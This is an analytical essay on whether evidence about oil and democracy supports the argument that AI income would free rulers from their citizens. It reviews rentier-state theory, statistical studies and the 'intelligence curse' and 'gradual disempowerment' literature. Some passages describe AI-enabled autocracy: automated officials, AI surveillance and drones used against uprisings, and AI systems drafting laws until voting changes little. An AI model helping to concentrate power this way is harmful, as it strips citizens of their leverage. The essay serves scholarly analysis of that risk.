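# What the disputed evidence on oil and democracy implies for the argument that AI income will disempower citizens

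## The claim that AI income would free rulers from their citizens

The political resource curse is the hypothesis that oil income makes a country less democratic or keeps it from becoming democratic. Political scientists and economists have disagreed about it for decades. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict that citizens would lose bargaining power if governments lived on income from AI, as some now live on income from oil, because those governments would no longer need their citizens' taxes or work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine 2025), a series of essays, makes this case at length. The comparison with oil supports the prediction only if oil really had the political effect that the hypothesis attributes to it and AI income resembles oil income in the respects that produced that effect.

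### Rents, rentier states and regimes

In economics, rent is income beyond what an owner must receive to keep a resource or asset in use. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, describes oil rent as the value of the oil produced minus the cost of producing it. A barrel that sells for 80 dollars and costs 20 to produce therefore yields a rent of 60. AI rents are profits above a competitive return that go to whoever controls AI systems, chips, energy or data centres. An AI company that only covers its costs and pays its investors a normal return collects no rent, however large its sales.

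A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing what its citizens produce. Scholars of the Middle East, who made the term familiar, usually add that the rents must come from abroad, because a government funded by a productive industry at home still depends on the people who work in it.

The phrase "resource curse" covers two different hypotheses. The older and better known one is that resource-rich nations do worse economically in the long run. Krugman credits Richard Auty with coining the term in 1993 and calls this idea "familiar though controversial". Frankel is more confident of it in *Is US facing resource curse?*. He reports that countries where fuels and minerals made up half of exports grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly between 1970 and 2024 than countries without resources. The second hypothesis is political, and it is the one that matters here.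 As Frankel states it, a government that controls oil has less need for tax revenue and so has little incentive to foster democracy. The AI literature sometimes cites evidence for one hypothesis in support of the other, but a finding about growth does not settle a question about democracy.

A democratic transition is a change from autocracy to democracy, and a democratic breakdown is the reverse. Oil could prevent transitions without causing breakdowns. It might pay for the police and subsidies that keep an autocrat in office, without harming democracy in a country where voters already decide how to spend the money.

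Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that, according to The Intelligence Curse, gets 75% of its state revenue from oil. But the kingdom was founded in 1932, some years before drillers found oil there in commercial quantities, so oil cannot have ended a Saudi democracy. At most, it helped the monarchy survive when it would otherwise have had to share power or give it up. Nobody can confirm even this, because we can't observe how Saudi Arabia would have developed without oil.

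### The argument as its authors give it

The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, gives two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People generate taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime. A government that taxes a diverse economy therefore gains from schools, roads, reliable courts and free inquiry, because these raise what its citizens can earn. An oil government gains much less from them. It invests in extracting the oil and getting it to port, but has no financial reason to raise its citizens' taxable earnings.

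Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would put other governments in the same position. Drago and Laine think AGI is more like coal or oil than like the plough or the computer. It takes immense capital to develop, and those who control it will probably be a few laboratories, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. States and companies that earn their rents from AGI will not rely on people for revenue, so they will "lose their incentives to invest in people". Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. In their example, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government that earns nothing from an educated workforce has no incentive to fund schools.

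They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to build up other industries and the workforce that goes with them. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving. Oil money also leaves a ruler in need of people to manage the state, whereas AI and robots could take over work across the economy, the army and the civil service. (That AI does not run out is a point about the technology. The rents from it could still shrink, if competitors drove down the price.)

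*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone seeks it. In its account, economies and states serve human wants partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. States have needed labour, taxes and soldiers, and the paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in holding that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. It uses rentier states to illustrate what happens when the need weakens. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend its wealth on the loyalty of elites and the military. The paper argues that if AI produced much of a country's output, and so of its tax revenue, the government would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties. It does not test the oil comparison,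 which it takes from the 1987 work of Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, the scholars most closely associated with rentier state theory.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the comparison before either work, in a letter to readers titled *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. He imagined a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract the oil, sells it, and spends the proceeds on security forces. Most of the population adds little to this ruler's income, so he has little incentive to educate people, keep them safe or protect their civil rights. Ng worried that AI could put much of humanity in the same position, and he thought the danger was greatest in countries that were already less democratic.

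Some later writers use a cruder version of the analogy. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on AI use, charged per unit of text a model processes. They defend it partly by pointing to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where, they write, most citizens live in abject poverty. For Oman, this conflicts with evidence Drago and Laine quote that public services expanded quickly and child mortality fell to well below the Middle East average. The error matters because it treats poverty as the feature rentier states share. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, is more careful and presents the intelligence curse as a hypothesis modelled on another hypothesis.

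### The revenue claim and the labour claim

The argument combines two claims about why rulers bargain with citizens. The revenue claim is that a ruler who lives on rents need not bargain with taxpayers. The labour claim is that a ruler who can do without citizens as workers, officials and soldiers has one less reason to bargain with them. Either claim could be true without the other. A government might draw its whole budget from a state-owned oil field and still depend on conscripts and clerks, or it might automate its army and offices and still depend on taxes from shopkeepers and landlords.

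Qatar comes close to the pure revenue case. *AI에 휩쓸려 구시대로 회귀?*, a 2026 column in the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, summarises an essay by Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who advises people curious about AI's future to look at petrostates. Oil and gas make up about 40% of Qatar's output and about 80% of its government's revenue, but the sector employs only 2% of the workforce, and most of those workers are foreigners. The country produces its wealth almost without its citizens. But the state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its borders. The ruler in Ng's letter also needs people, and has to spend his oil money on security forces because nothing else will protect him.

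That remaining need constrains autocrats, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways it does so. A government that antagonises its police and soldiers too much, or harms the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or their standing aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would not need them if AI systems loyal to him could do the same work.

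Some governments have already said that they want AI to do much of their officials' work. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky collects examples in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky argues that automation appeals to dictators because capable subordinates can turn on them. Dictators therefore tend to pick loyal mediocrities and govern badly, whereas a machine might be both capable and obedient. He doubts that the project will succeed, because he argues that AI systems will still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, at least for the foreseeable future. Local officials can also resist. A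 Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

Gunitsky's doubts are more reassuring for engineers than for ordinary citizens. A ruler who depends on a few hundred specialists has to bargain with them, but the labour claim would still hold for everybody else. A more basic objection is that AI may never replace most workers. The survey of doctrines quotes Yann LeCun, who expects something not very different from earlier technological revolutions, in which machines took over physical work and some office tasks. It also reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have said that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances. Evidence from oil states cannot settle whether AI will replace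 most workers.

### The steps, and which of them oil can test

The argument has six steps. Only its strongest form, in which citizens lose their value both as taxpayers and as workers, depends on all six.

| Step in the argument | Can evidence from oil states test it? |
|---|---|
| AI yields large rents. | No. This is a forecast about the profits of AI companies and their suppliers. |
| The state or a small group captures the rents. | Only by analogy. Oil histories show how ownership and tax terms affect who gets the money. |
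| The rents replace revenue from citizens. | In part. Researchers can check whether governments with oil money tax their citizens less. |
| Rulers then respond less to citizens. | Yes. This is the political resource curse itself. |
| AI also replaces citizens' labour in the economy, the civil service and the army. | Hardly. Gulf states that rely on foreign workers offer a partial parallel. |
| Existing institutions do not prevent the result. | In part. Researchers can compare countries that were democratic before they had oil with countries that were not. |

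The effect of AI income on rulers depends on whether governments or companies capture the rents. In an oil state the government is usually the main recipient, whereas AI rents go first to companies and their shareholders. *How the AI Boom Could Trigger a New Dutch Disease*, a post from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, argues that revenue from the gas discovered in the Netherlands in 1959 flowed largely to the state, which could set it aside, while the gains from AI accrue to a small group of people through the rising value of shares that do not yet trade on any exchange. If that continues, AI will leave rulers dependent on the companies, and the political danger will be the companies' influence over the government. Drago and Laine allow for both outcomes. They expect states to live on corporate taxes, but also expect the AI laboratories to become "the new rentiers", which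 sell their systems to every other business and collect a rent from all economic activity.

The Kyunghyang Shinmun column describes a plan by US senator Bernie Sanders to share the gains from AI through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a public wealth fund. The fund would spread AI income more widely, but it would also give the government a large income that does not come from taxing citizens. According to the revenue claim, such an income would free rulers from their citizens. Whether it did would depend on who controlled the fund.

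The replacement of citizens' revenue is also less straightforward than the oil comparison suggests, because two things have to happen: labour taxes must fall away, and AI rents must reach the treasury in their place. Irwin and colleagues give a formula for the first, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Let α be the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε an elasticity that governs how the taxable labour base responds. The most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP, is then

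(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

This example uses an ε of 0.5, purely for illustration. If labour earns 60% of income, about its long-run share in the United States, the ceiling is 46% of GDP. If labour's share fell to 10%, the ceiling would fall below 10% of GDP.

The formula covers only the loss. To get the gain, governments would have to tax AI companies successfully, and Irwin and colleagues warn that multinational firms can shift their intangible assets, and the profits with them, to low-tax countries, which would leave governments in fiscal crisis. That warning fits badly with their comparison to rentier states. A rentier government has plenty of money without having to ask anyone for it, while a government in fiscal crisis has to bargain with whoever can still pay. A country could be in both situations at different times, but the evidence from oil-rich states applies only when the government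 has plenty of money.

### Three outcomes that the argument runs together

Suppose that rents do make rulers less responsive. What would citizens lose? The AI literature moves between three answers.

The claim that AI income would free rulers from their citizens could mean any of three outcomes. The first is a blocked democratic transition, in which an autocracy that would have become a democracy does not. The second is democratic breakdown, in which a working democracy becomes an autocracy. The third is neglect of welfare, in which a government of any kind stops paying for schools, clinics and income support. *The Intelligence Curse* introduces the resource curse as a failure to improve ordinary citizens' living standards, which is a claim about welfare, but later cites a study of whether oil discoveries make countries less democratic. Ng's letter defines the curse in terms of democracy,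 then mainly raises concerns about human rights and whether people thrive. *Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on citizens losing influence over the state.

Autocracies with similar resource income can differ in their citizens' welfare. Oman under Sultan Qaboos stayed an autocracy but built up its public services. Equatorial Guinea, with about the same resource rents per head, also stayed an autocracy, and most of its people remained in abject poverty. The political resource curse is a claim about democracy, so it is a mistake to treat Oman's public services as a counterexample or Equatorial Guinea's poverty as proof.

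Whether oil prolongs autocracies and whether it breaks democracies are separate questions, and they matter to different countries when applied to AI. In China or the Gulf monarchies, AI income might help existing autocracies last. Citizens of the United States or Germany already live in democracies, so they need to know whether rents break democracies. Even solid evidence that oil prolongs autocracies would tell them little about this.

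Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which countries still hold elections and politicians nominally decide, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on them and carry them out, so voting changes less and less. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes, because democracy achieves less without a formal change of regime. Researchers who count only transitions and breakdowns would miss this decline, so the absence of breakdowns in an oil study cannot rule it out.

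### What Drago and Laine concede

Drago and Laine do not claim that resource wealth always ruins a country or that the intelligence curse is inevitable. They present Norway as a country that escaped, since it had a stable democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil and has used its oil rents to benefit its people. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided this harm. But Drago and Laine argue that few states resemble Norway and that building such institutions takes a long time. They name economic diversification as another way to escape, though they expect the incentive to diversify to be far weaker with AI because, unlike oil, it does not run out.

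Drago and Laine also concede that some autocracies have provided well for their people under pressure. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers in most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine raise three objections to relying on this. First, rulers still have the underlying incentive to neglect people. Second, a regime that has bought its people off can return to repression. Third, a state with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising, so threats of revolt would lose their force. The third objection extends the labour claim to surveillance and military force, and it depends on forecasts about the technology rather than on evidence from oil states.

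Drago and Laine conclude that breaking the curse probably requires democracy. On the oil evidence, their case is therefore weakest for the established democracies where many of the leading AI companies are based, which most resemble the exceptions they grant. To extend the argument to these countries, they turn to competition between states. Cultures and institutions change slowly, they write, but in the long run states have to adopt social structures that can compete, and a country that paid its citizens an income out of taxes on AI could fall behind one that did not.

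Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives a reason to doubt that democracies would drift so passively. The people who stand to lose their economic value still hold considerable political power, and the US government could tax the leading laboratories, expropriate them or suppress automation by law. The essay argues that technology firms know this and so have an interest in calming the public with concessions first. Citizens have the most leverage while they still pay the taxes and staff the state. If the labour claim is right, citizens of a democracy that waits until automation is complete to decide who owns the proceeds will have less leverage over that decision than they have now.

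## Theories of how oil income changes a ruler's incentives

Scholars of the Middle East argued that rents free rulers from their citizens long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran was mainly about oil money's effects on the country's economy. But as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he ended it by briefly observing that a state that receives large payments from foreigners can expand without taxing its citizens. Its government, he argued, becomes independent of them and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

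Beblawi, Luciani and others developed this observation into a general theory in the 1980s. They described oil states as "allocation states", which mainly hand out money that they did not have to raise at home, and they reversed an old slogan to read "no representation without taxation". Beblawi also added to the definition of a rentier state the condition that only a few people take part in generating the rent, while the rest distribute or use it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes this condition.

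The countries these scholars studied had all long been autocracies, so the scholars used oil to explain why the regimes were stable. As Smith and Waldner point out, the scholars did not claim that oil had made the regimes autocratic. The original theory therefore covered blocked transitions to democracy but not democratic breakdowns.

### Taxes, spending and repression

Mahdavy's observation already contained three ways oil can lead to autocracy: low taxes weaken citizens' demand for a voice in government, government spending buys support, and oil money pays for repression. Later writers often failed to distinguish them. Ross separated them so that he could test them.

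The tax channel begins when oil money lets a government tax its citizens lightly or not at all. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, so they make fewer demands for representation, and the ruler can refuse the demands that remain. The idea comes from historians' argument that people in early modern England and France began to demand representation when monarchs tried to raise taxes. Some Middle Eastern cases seem to fit. Jill Crystal found that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil, and Laurie Brand argued that Jordan faced more pressure for representation when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s.

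John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, was not persuaded. He saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not then demanded democracy. His objection targets the weakest step in the channel, from anger about taxes to a demand for representation. Angry taxpayers can demand a parliament, but they can also demand lower taxes, hide their income or revolt. Researchers have since run experiments to find out which of these responses taxation produces.

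A government with oil money can pay for jobs, subsidies and favours, and people who benefit from these have less reason to want a different government. This spending channel does not depend on taxes. Most autocrats buy support this way, but oil gives them a larger budget with fewer constraints. Ross cites studies that found this pattern in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule. Government money can also keep independent businesses and associations from forming, which leaves citizens without organisations they could use to press for rights. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intend this. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions, whereas Ruth First thought that Libya had no consistent policy against a business class and that the state's own ventures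 left little room for one.

Repression works even if citizens want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, because the ruler can pay for enough police and soldiers to stop them. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its armed forces and trained a special presidential guard. But an oil state may build a large army to prepare for a separatist war rather than to suppress democrats. Oil and minerals often lie in regions where an ethnic or religious minority lives, and disputes over who owns the resources can turn violent.

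Spending and repression do not always keep an oil-rich ruler in power. The Shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military and still lost power in the 1979 revolution. The sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed his fall partly to his failure to rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class. Oil money paid for an army but did not give him supporters with their own reasons to defend him.

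Ross tested the channels with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He first estimated how much less democratic oil exporters were, then added a measure of each channel to see how much the estimated effect of oil shrank. If oil harms democracy by lowering taxes, for example, the effect should shrink once taxes are taken into account. It shrank by 17% when he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, incomes and profits, by 7% when he added government consumption, and by 6% when he added military spending. When he used the number of military personnel instead of military spending, the effect grew by 7%.

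These results support the tax channel more than the others, but most of oil's estimated effect remained in every test. The measures were also imprecise, since government consumption includes the salaries of useful teachers as well as idle clients, and military budgets cover defending the border as well as controlling the population. Ross himself called the method crude. The tax effect also lost statistical significance when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. He concluded that people react to a tax increase right away or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that centuries of taxation slowly built parliaments.

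### Two opposite predictions about welfare

All three channels lead to less democracy, but they don't determine how well citizens live. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, show that scholars have made opposite predictions about citizens' welfare. Rentier-state theorists such as Beblawi and Luciani expected oil rulers to provide generous welfare in return for political quiet, an exchange political scientists call co-optation. Economists and political scientists who build formal models mostly expected rulers to neglect their citizens.

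| | Co-optation | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| What do schools and clinics do to the ruler's hold on power? | They make people content and quiet. | They give people the means to organise against him. |
| How much does the ruler gain in taxes from healthier, better educated citizens? | Little, but he has money to spare. | Little, so he saves the money. |
| Who receives the rent? | Much of the population, through services, subsidies and public jobs. | The ruler and a small circle around him. |

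Both camps assume that rulers want above all to stay in power and accept that an oil ruler earns little from his citizens' productivity, but they disagree about how welfare affects the risk of losing power. Educated people are usually better at organising, but Eibl and Hertog cite research which found that governments have used schools to instil compliance, so mass education could still serve as co-optation. They also criticise rentier-state theorists, who treated welfare as an almost automatic result of oil, for never spelling out the calculation that would make a ruler generous.

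In the model of Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), a ruler can neglect citizens by using divide and rule. Citizens could depose a thieving ruler if they cooperated, but he threatens to punish any group that moves against him first and promises to pay the other groups for staying out of it. Each group expects the others to take the money, so no group acts. Rents from oil or foreign aid make the promise of payment credible. The ruler need not spend any of this money on the population, because the promise is enough to keep the groups from cooperating.

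In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith start from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. They call these supporters the winning coalition and the larger pool they come from the selectorate. In a country with a directly elected president, the selectorate is all adults and the coalition is half of them. In a military junta, the coalition may be a few officers. A leader can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards such as inflated contracts, but these become too expensive when the coalition is large, so the leader has to provide public goods, which benefit everyone.

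A ruler also has to prevent revolution, either by providing more public goods, so that people have less to rebel about, or by restricting what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call coordination goods. These include a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication, without which people find it hard to organise a revolt. But people also use these freedoms to trade and find work, so restricting them makes the economy less productive. The restrictions therefore reduce the revenue of a ruler who lives on taxes, while a ruler who lives on oil or foreign aid can impose them and lose almost none.

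Restriction then strengthens the ruler's position. He has to compensate his coalition for the goods it loses along with everyone else, but this costs little when the coalition is small. Its members also become more loyal, because life outside the coalition is now worse. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith develop the formal model behind this argument.

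The model therefore predicts neglect most strongly for a ruler who has oil and depends on few supporters. A leader who relies on taxes and a large coalition does better by expanding public goods. A democracy with large rents would fall between these cases. The rents would let its leader restrict the press, but the leader would still need the votes of millions of people who benefit from a free one. The model gives much less reason to fear for such a country than for an autocracy with the same oil.

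### When the threat of revolt decides

Eibl and Hertog treat neglect as the normal outcome and argue that a ruler departs from it when he faces an organised movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. He can lose everything to such a movement, and he can draw people away from it by giving them schools and clinics.

A ruler could rely on force alone, but soldiers may defect or the conflict may grow. A ruler without oil often has to choose between paying soldiers and paying teachers, but one with oil can pay both without taxing the elite. He will also prefer handing out welfare to sharing power, because welfare leaves him in control of policy. Withdrawing the benefits would give the opposition a cause, so the programmes tend to last.

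Other threats do not have this effect. Separatists want to leave the country, so a ruler cannot easily win them over with a national health service. He can pay off elite rivals individually. Protests that fade within weeks do not force him to make lasting changes. The theory can thus explain why Oman expanded its services when a Marxist insurgency threatened the regime, and why Equatorial Guinea did not expand its own.

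To test this on more countries, Eibl and Hertog identified when such movements became a substantial threat, then used data from unaffected countries to estimate how each threatened country would otherwise have developed. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least 500 dollars of oil rent per head. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment in the oil-rich countries was on average 15 percentage points higher than estimated, and access to health care and education was more equal. In oil-poor countries, such threats had no detectable effect on secondary enrolment. Separatist movements in oil-rich countries had mixed effects.

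The enrolment estimate comes from only nine oil-rich countries. The welfare gains appeared only where the movement was leftist, perhaps because leftists demand redistribution in a way that religious or fascist movements may not. Revolts are also not random, since poor services can help cause them. Eibl and Hertog use statistical controls to reduce this problem but do not claim to have removed it.

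Physical repression also increased after every type of threat, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries. This helps to reconcile the findings with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, in which a ruler with oil income responds to the threat of revolution by restricting what people need to organise. A ruler can open clinics and close newspapers in the same year, because newspapers help people organise far more than clinics do. Schools are a harder case because they make people better off but also better able to oppose the ruler.

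### Oil and the fear of redistribution

Thad Dunning's 2008 book *Crude Democracy* sets out a model in which oil can help democracy. In an unequal country, a poor majority that gains the vote can tax the rich and spend the money on itself, so the rich resist democracy or support coups against it. If the government has oil money, however, it can pay for much of what the majority wants without taxing private fortunes, which gives the rich less reason to fight democracy.

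Dunning also allows for an opposite effect. Oil makes control of the state more valuable, so whoever holds power has more to lose by sharing it. In an invented example, voters want 100 of public spending and the rich would pay 80 of it in taxes, so democracy costs the rich 80. If the state receives 60 from oil, only 40 has to come from taxes, and the rich pay 32 at the same proportion. But they also lose whatever part of the oil money they would have kept under a dictatorship. If that is 30, democracy costs them 62 instead of 80, and oil has made them more willing to accept it. If they would have kept all 60, democracy costs them 92, and oil has made them less willing.

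Dunning expects the democratic effect to outweigh the authoritarian one in countries that have very unequal private wealth and a substantial economy besides oil. Where wealth is that unequal, the rich have much to fear from taxation. Latin America comes closest to meeting these conditions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Dunning found that dictatorships in the region were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Smith and Waldner note that Terry Lynn Karl had earlier argued that oil kept Venezuela a stable democracy for decades.

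The tax channel and Dunning's model both start from the fact that oil lets a government tax less. In the tax channel, low taxes make the public less insistent on having a say in government, whereas in Dunning's model they make the rich less determined to deny ordinary people one. Which effect is larger depends on what was blocking democracy before. Oil makes public apathy worse where that was the obstacle, but it may remove the opposition of a frightened landowning class. Dunning's model also gives a reason to expect fewer coups against existing democracies.

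Dunning's model assumes that oil money reaches the state without first belonging to the rich. AI rents may not meet this condition because they reach companies first. Taxing the companies' shareholders would be the redistribution that the rich in the model fear.

### What rent does and does not change

*Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) models a self-interested ruler who diverts resources for his own consumption but can also invest in public goods that make society more productive. A much simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, can show how oil changes such a ruler's incentives.

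Suppose schooling costs a ruler 10 and raises his citizens' output by 60. If he taxes output at 25%, he collects an extra 15 and gains 5. If he also receives 100 in oil rent, schooling still costs 10 and returns 15, so a ruler who cares only about money should keep paying for it. The theory that oil governments neglect education because they get their money elsewhere therefore needs a further step, and there are three candidates.

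The simplest theory is that a rich ruler has less need for the money that schooling his citizens would bring in. But if the cost and the return are both in money, he cares less about both, and schooling still pays. The theory works only if schooling also requires something other than money from him, such as effort or a concession to people he would rather ignore.

Another possible explanation is the burden of collecting tax, which requires inspectors and offices and may lead taxpayers to make demands. A ruler with 100 from oil may decide that collecting as much tax is no longer worth the trouble and cut the rate to 10%. Schooling then returns 6 and no longer covers its cost. An oil government that kept its tax rate at 25% would keep its incentive to educate people.

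The ruler may also fear educated opponents. Suppose schooling raises the chance of a successful revolt by 3 percentage points. If holding power is worth 100 to him, that risk lowers the value of schooling by 3, to 12, which is enough for him to pay for it. If oil raises the value of power to 200, the risk lowers the value of schooling by 6, to 9, and he stops paying. If schooling instead makes revolt less likely, oil makes it worth more to him, because he gains more from keeping people calm. Either way, oil makes the political effect of schooling matter more to him, and the dispute between co-optation and neglect is largely about whether schooling makes revolt more or less likely.

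AI would change a different part of the calculation. Suppose AI does so much of the work that schooling raises citizens' output by only 20. At a tax rate of 25%, the ruler collects 5 in extra revenue, which is less than the schooling costs. He may still pay for it to prevent unrest. If schooling lowers the chance of revolt by 5 percentage points and the regime is worth 200 to him, the reduced risk is worth 10, which brings his total return to 15. But if better surveillance and policing mean that schooling lowers the chance of revolt by only 1 point, the reduced risk is worth 2. His total return is then 7, so he stops paying for schooling because it costs more than that.

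| Situation (illustrative) | Return in taxes | Value of the change in revolt risk | Total, against a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 15 | 0 | 15: invests |
| 100 of oil rent, nothing else changes | 15 | 0 | 15: invests |
| Oil, and the ruler cuts the tax rate to 10% | 6 | 0 | 6: stops |
| Oil, and schooling raises the risk of revolt by 3 points | 15 | −6 | 9: stops |
| AI cuts the output gain to 20 | 5 | 0 | 5: stops |
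| AI, and schooling lowers the risk of revolt by 5 points | 5 | 10 | 15: invests |
| AI with better repression, and schooling lowers the risk by 1 point | 5 | 2 | 7: stops |

The AI rows assume that AI replaces educated workers. If AI instead made them more productive, and schooling raised output by 90, the return in taxes would be 22.5 and the ruler would have more reason to educate people than before.

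### Why the labour claim does not follow from the revenue claim

In the oil rows of the example, citizens are as productive as before, and the ruler's behaviour changes only because of what he decides about taxes or fears about revolt. In the AI rows, the citizens' usefulness to him changes, and this can happen even if he receives no AI rent. If a country bought all its AI services from foreign companies, for example, the value of its workers could fall while its treasury gained nothing, so the labour claim would hold without the revenue claim.

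Theories of oil politics mostly assume that rulers depend on people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call oil and aid "free resources" because this income hardly depends on citizens' work, but in their theory the leader must still spend it on a coalition whose support he needs. Oil gives him more to spend without changing how many supporters he needs, whereas automated ministries and armies might reduce that number. Eibl and Hertog similarly argue that rulers provide welfare because an organised population can overthrow them. Oil does not remove this motive, but automated force could.

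The theory in this literature closest to the labour claim is what Ross calls the modernization effect. He takes it from Ronald Inglehart, who argued that economic development usually moves people into specialised jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and acquire skills that give them bargaining power against elites. Growth from oil may create few such jobs, so workers never gain that power. Like the labour claim, this theory is about work rather than taxes. But it describes workers who never had bargaining power, whereas the argument about AI is that workers would lose the bargaining power they have.

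## Statistical studies of many countries over long periods

These theories disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* credits Ross's 2001 article with the first statistical comparison of this kind. Ross measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, and democracy by the Polity score, a yearly rating of a country's political institutions, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 10. He found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic five years later than countries with similar incomes, religions and earlier scores, and that the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

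The estimate was about a third to a half as large in versions that also allowed for lower average democracy in sub-Saharan Africa and in the Middle East or the Arabian Peninsula. Much of the apparent effect of oil was therefore a difference between regions, and regions differ in far more than oil. Kuwait and Sweden, for example, have different neighbours, religions and histories of foreign rule. Researchers can allow only for differences that somebody has measured. If something unmeasured in the history of the Gulf made its monarchies durable, researchers comparing countries would wrongly attribute their durability to oil.

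### Comparing a country with its own past

Researchers usually deal with lasting differences of this kind with country fixed effects. They give each country its own baseline and study only how far its level of democracy moves from that baseline as its oil income changes.

Suppose that in 1975 an oil country scores 20 out of 100 for democracy and a country without oil scores 50. A researcher who simply compared them would attribute the whole 30-point gap to oil. Country fixed effects remove this gap, because the oil country may have been less democratic for other reasons. Now suppose the oil country's oil income soars, and by 1995 it scores 30 while the other country scores 70. The oil country has gained 10 points and the other country 20. If the researcher also uses year fixed effects, which remove changes common to all countries, the estimated effect of the extra oil income is a loss of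 10 points.

The method cannot remove differences that change over time, such as a civil war that begins in the same decade as an oil boom. It also provides little information about a country whose oil income hardly varies.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil. They collected data going back to 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and disputed the conclusion.

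Haber and Menaldo plotted resource income against Polity score for each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In 8 countries, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher, as the political resource curse predicts. In 19 it tended to be higher, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. For 18 countries they also had figures on fiscal reliance, the share of government revenue that comes from resources. They found that fiscal reliance and democracy did not move together over the long run in these countries.

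Haber and Menaldo's broadest test pooled 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, with fixed effects for countries and years. It also controlled for income, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region and the world. They measured oil income per head as the value of a country's oil and gas production divided by its population. An extra 1,000 dollars went with a gain of 0.055 points the next year on a democracy scale from 0 to 100. The gain was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, but it was tiny. They concluded that there was no resource curse and perhaps even a slight blessing.

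### The missing comparison group

Andersen and Ross objected that the country-by-country work had no comparison group. A medical trial in which most patients get better does not show that the drug is harmless, because patients who did not take it may have recovered faster. In the example above, the oil country's democracy score rose along with its oil income, which would look like evidence against a curse even though the country fell further behind the one without oil.

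Haber and Menaldo classified 11 of the 34 oil producers among the 53 countries as blessed by oil, 3 as cursed and 20 as neither. As a group, these producers became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries that did not rely on oil did so faster, and the gap between the two groups widened from about 1980.

This objection does not apply to the test with 163 countries, which included countries without oil and removed worldwide trends. Haber and Menaldo also ran tests that compared resource producers with other countries in the same region. Andersen and Ross objected instead that the large test assumed oil had the same political effect throughout two centuries. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860. In 1918, Mexico became the first to produce 100 dollars' worth per head. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, but 49 did by 2006. Most years in the dataset therefore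 provide little information about oil, and averaging across the whole period could hide a recent effect.

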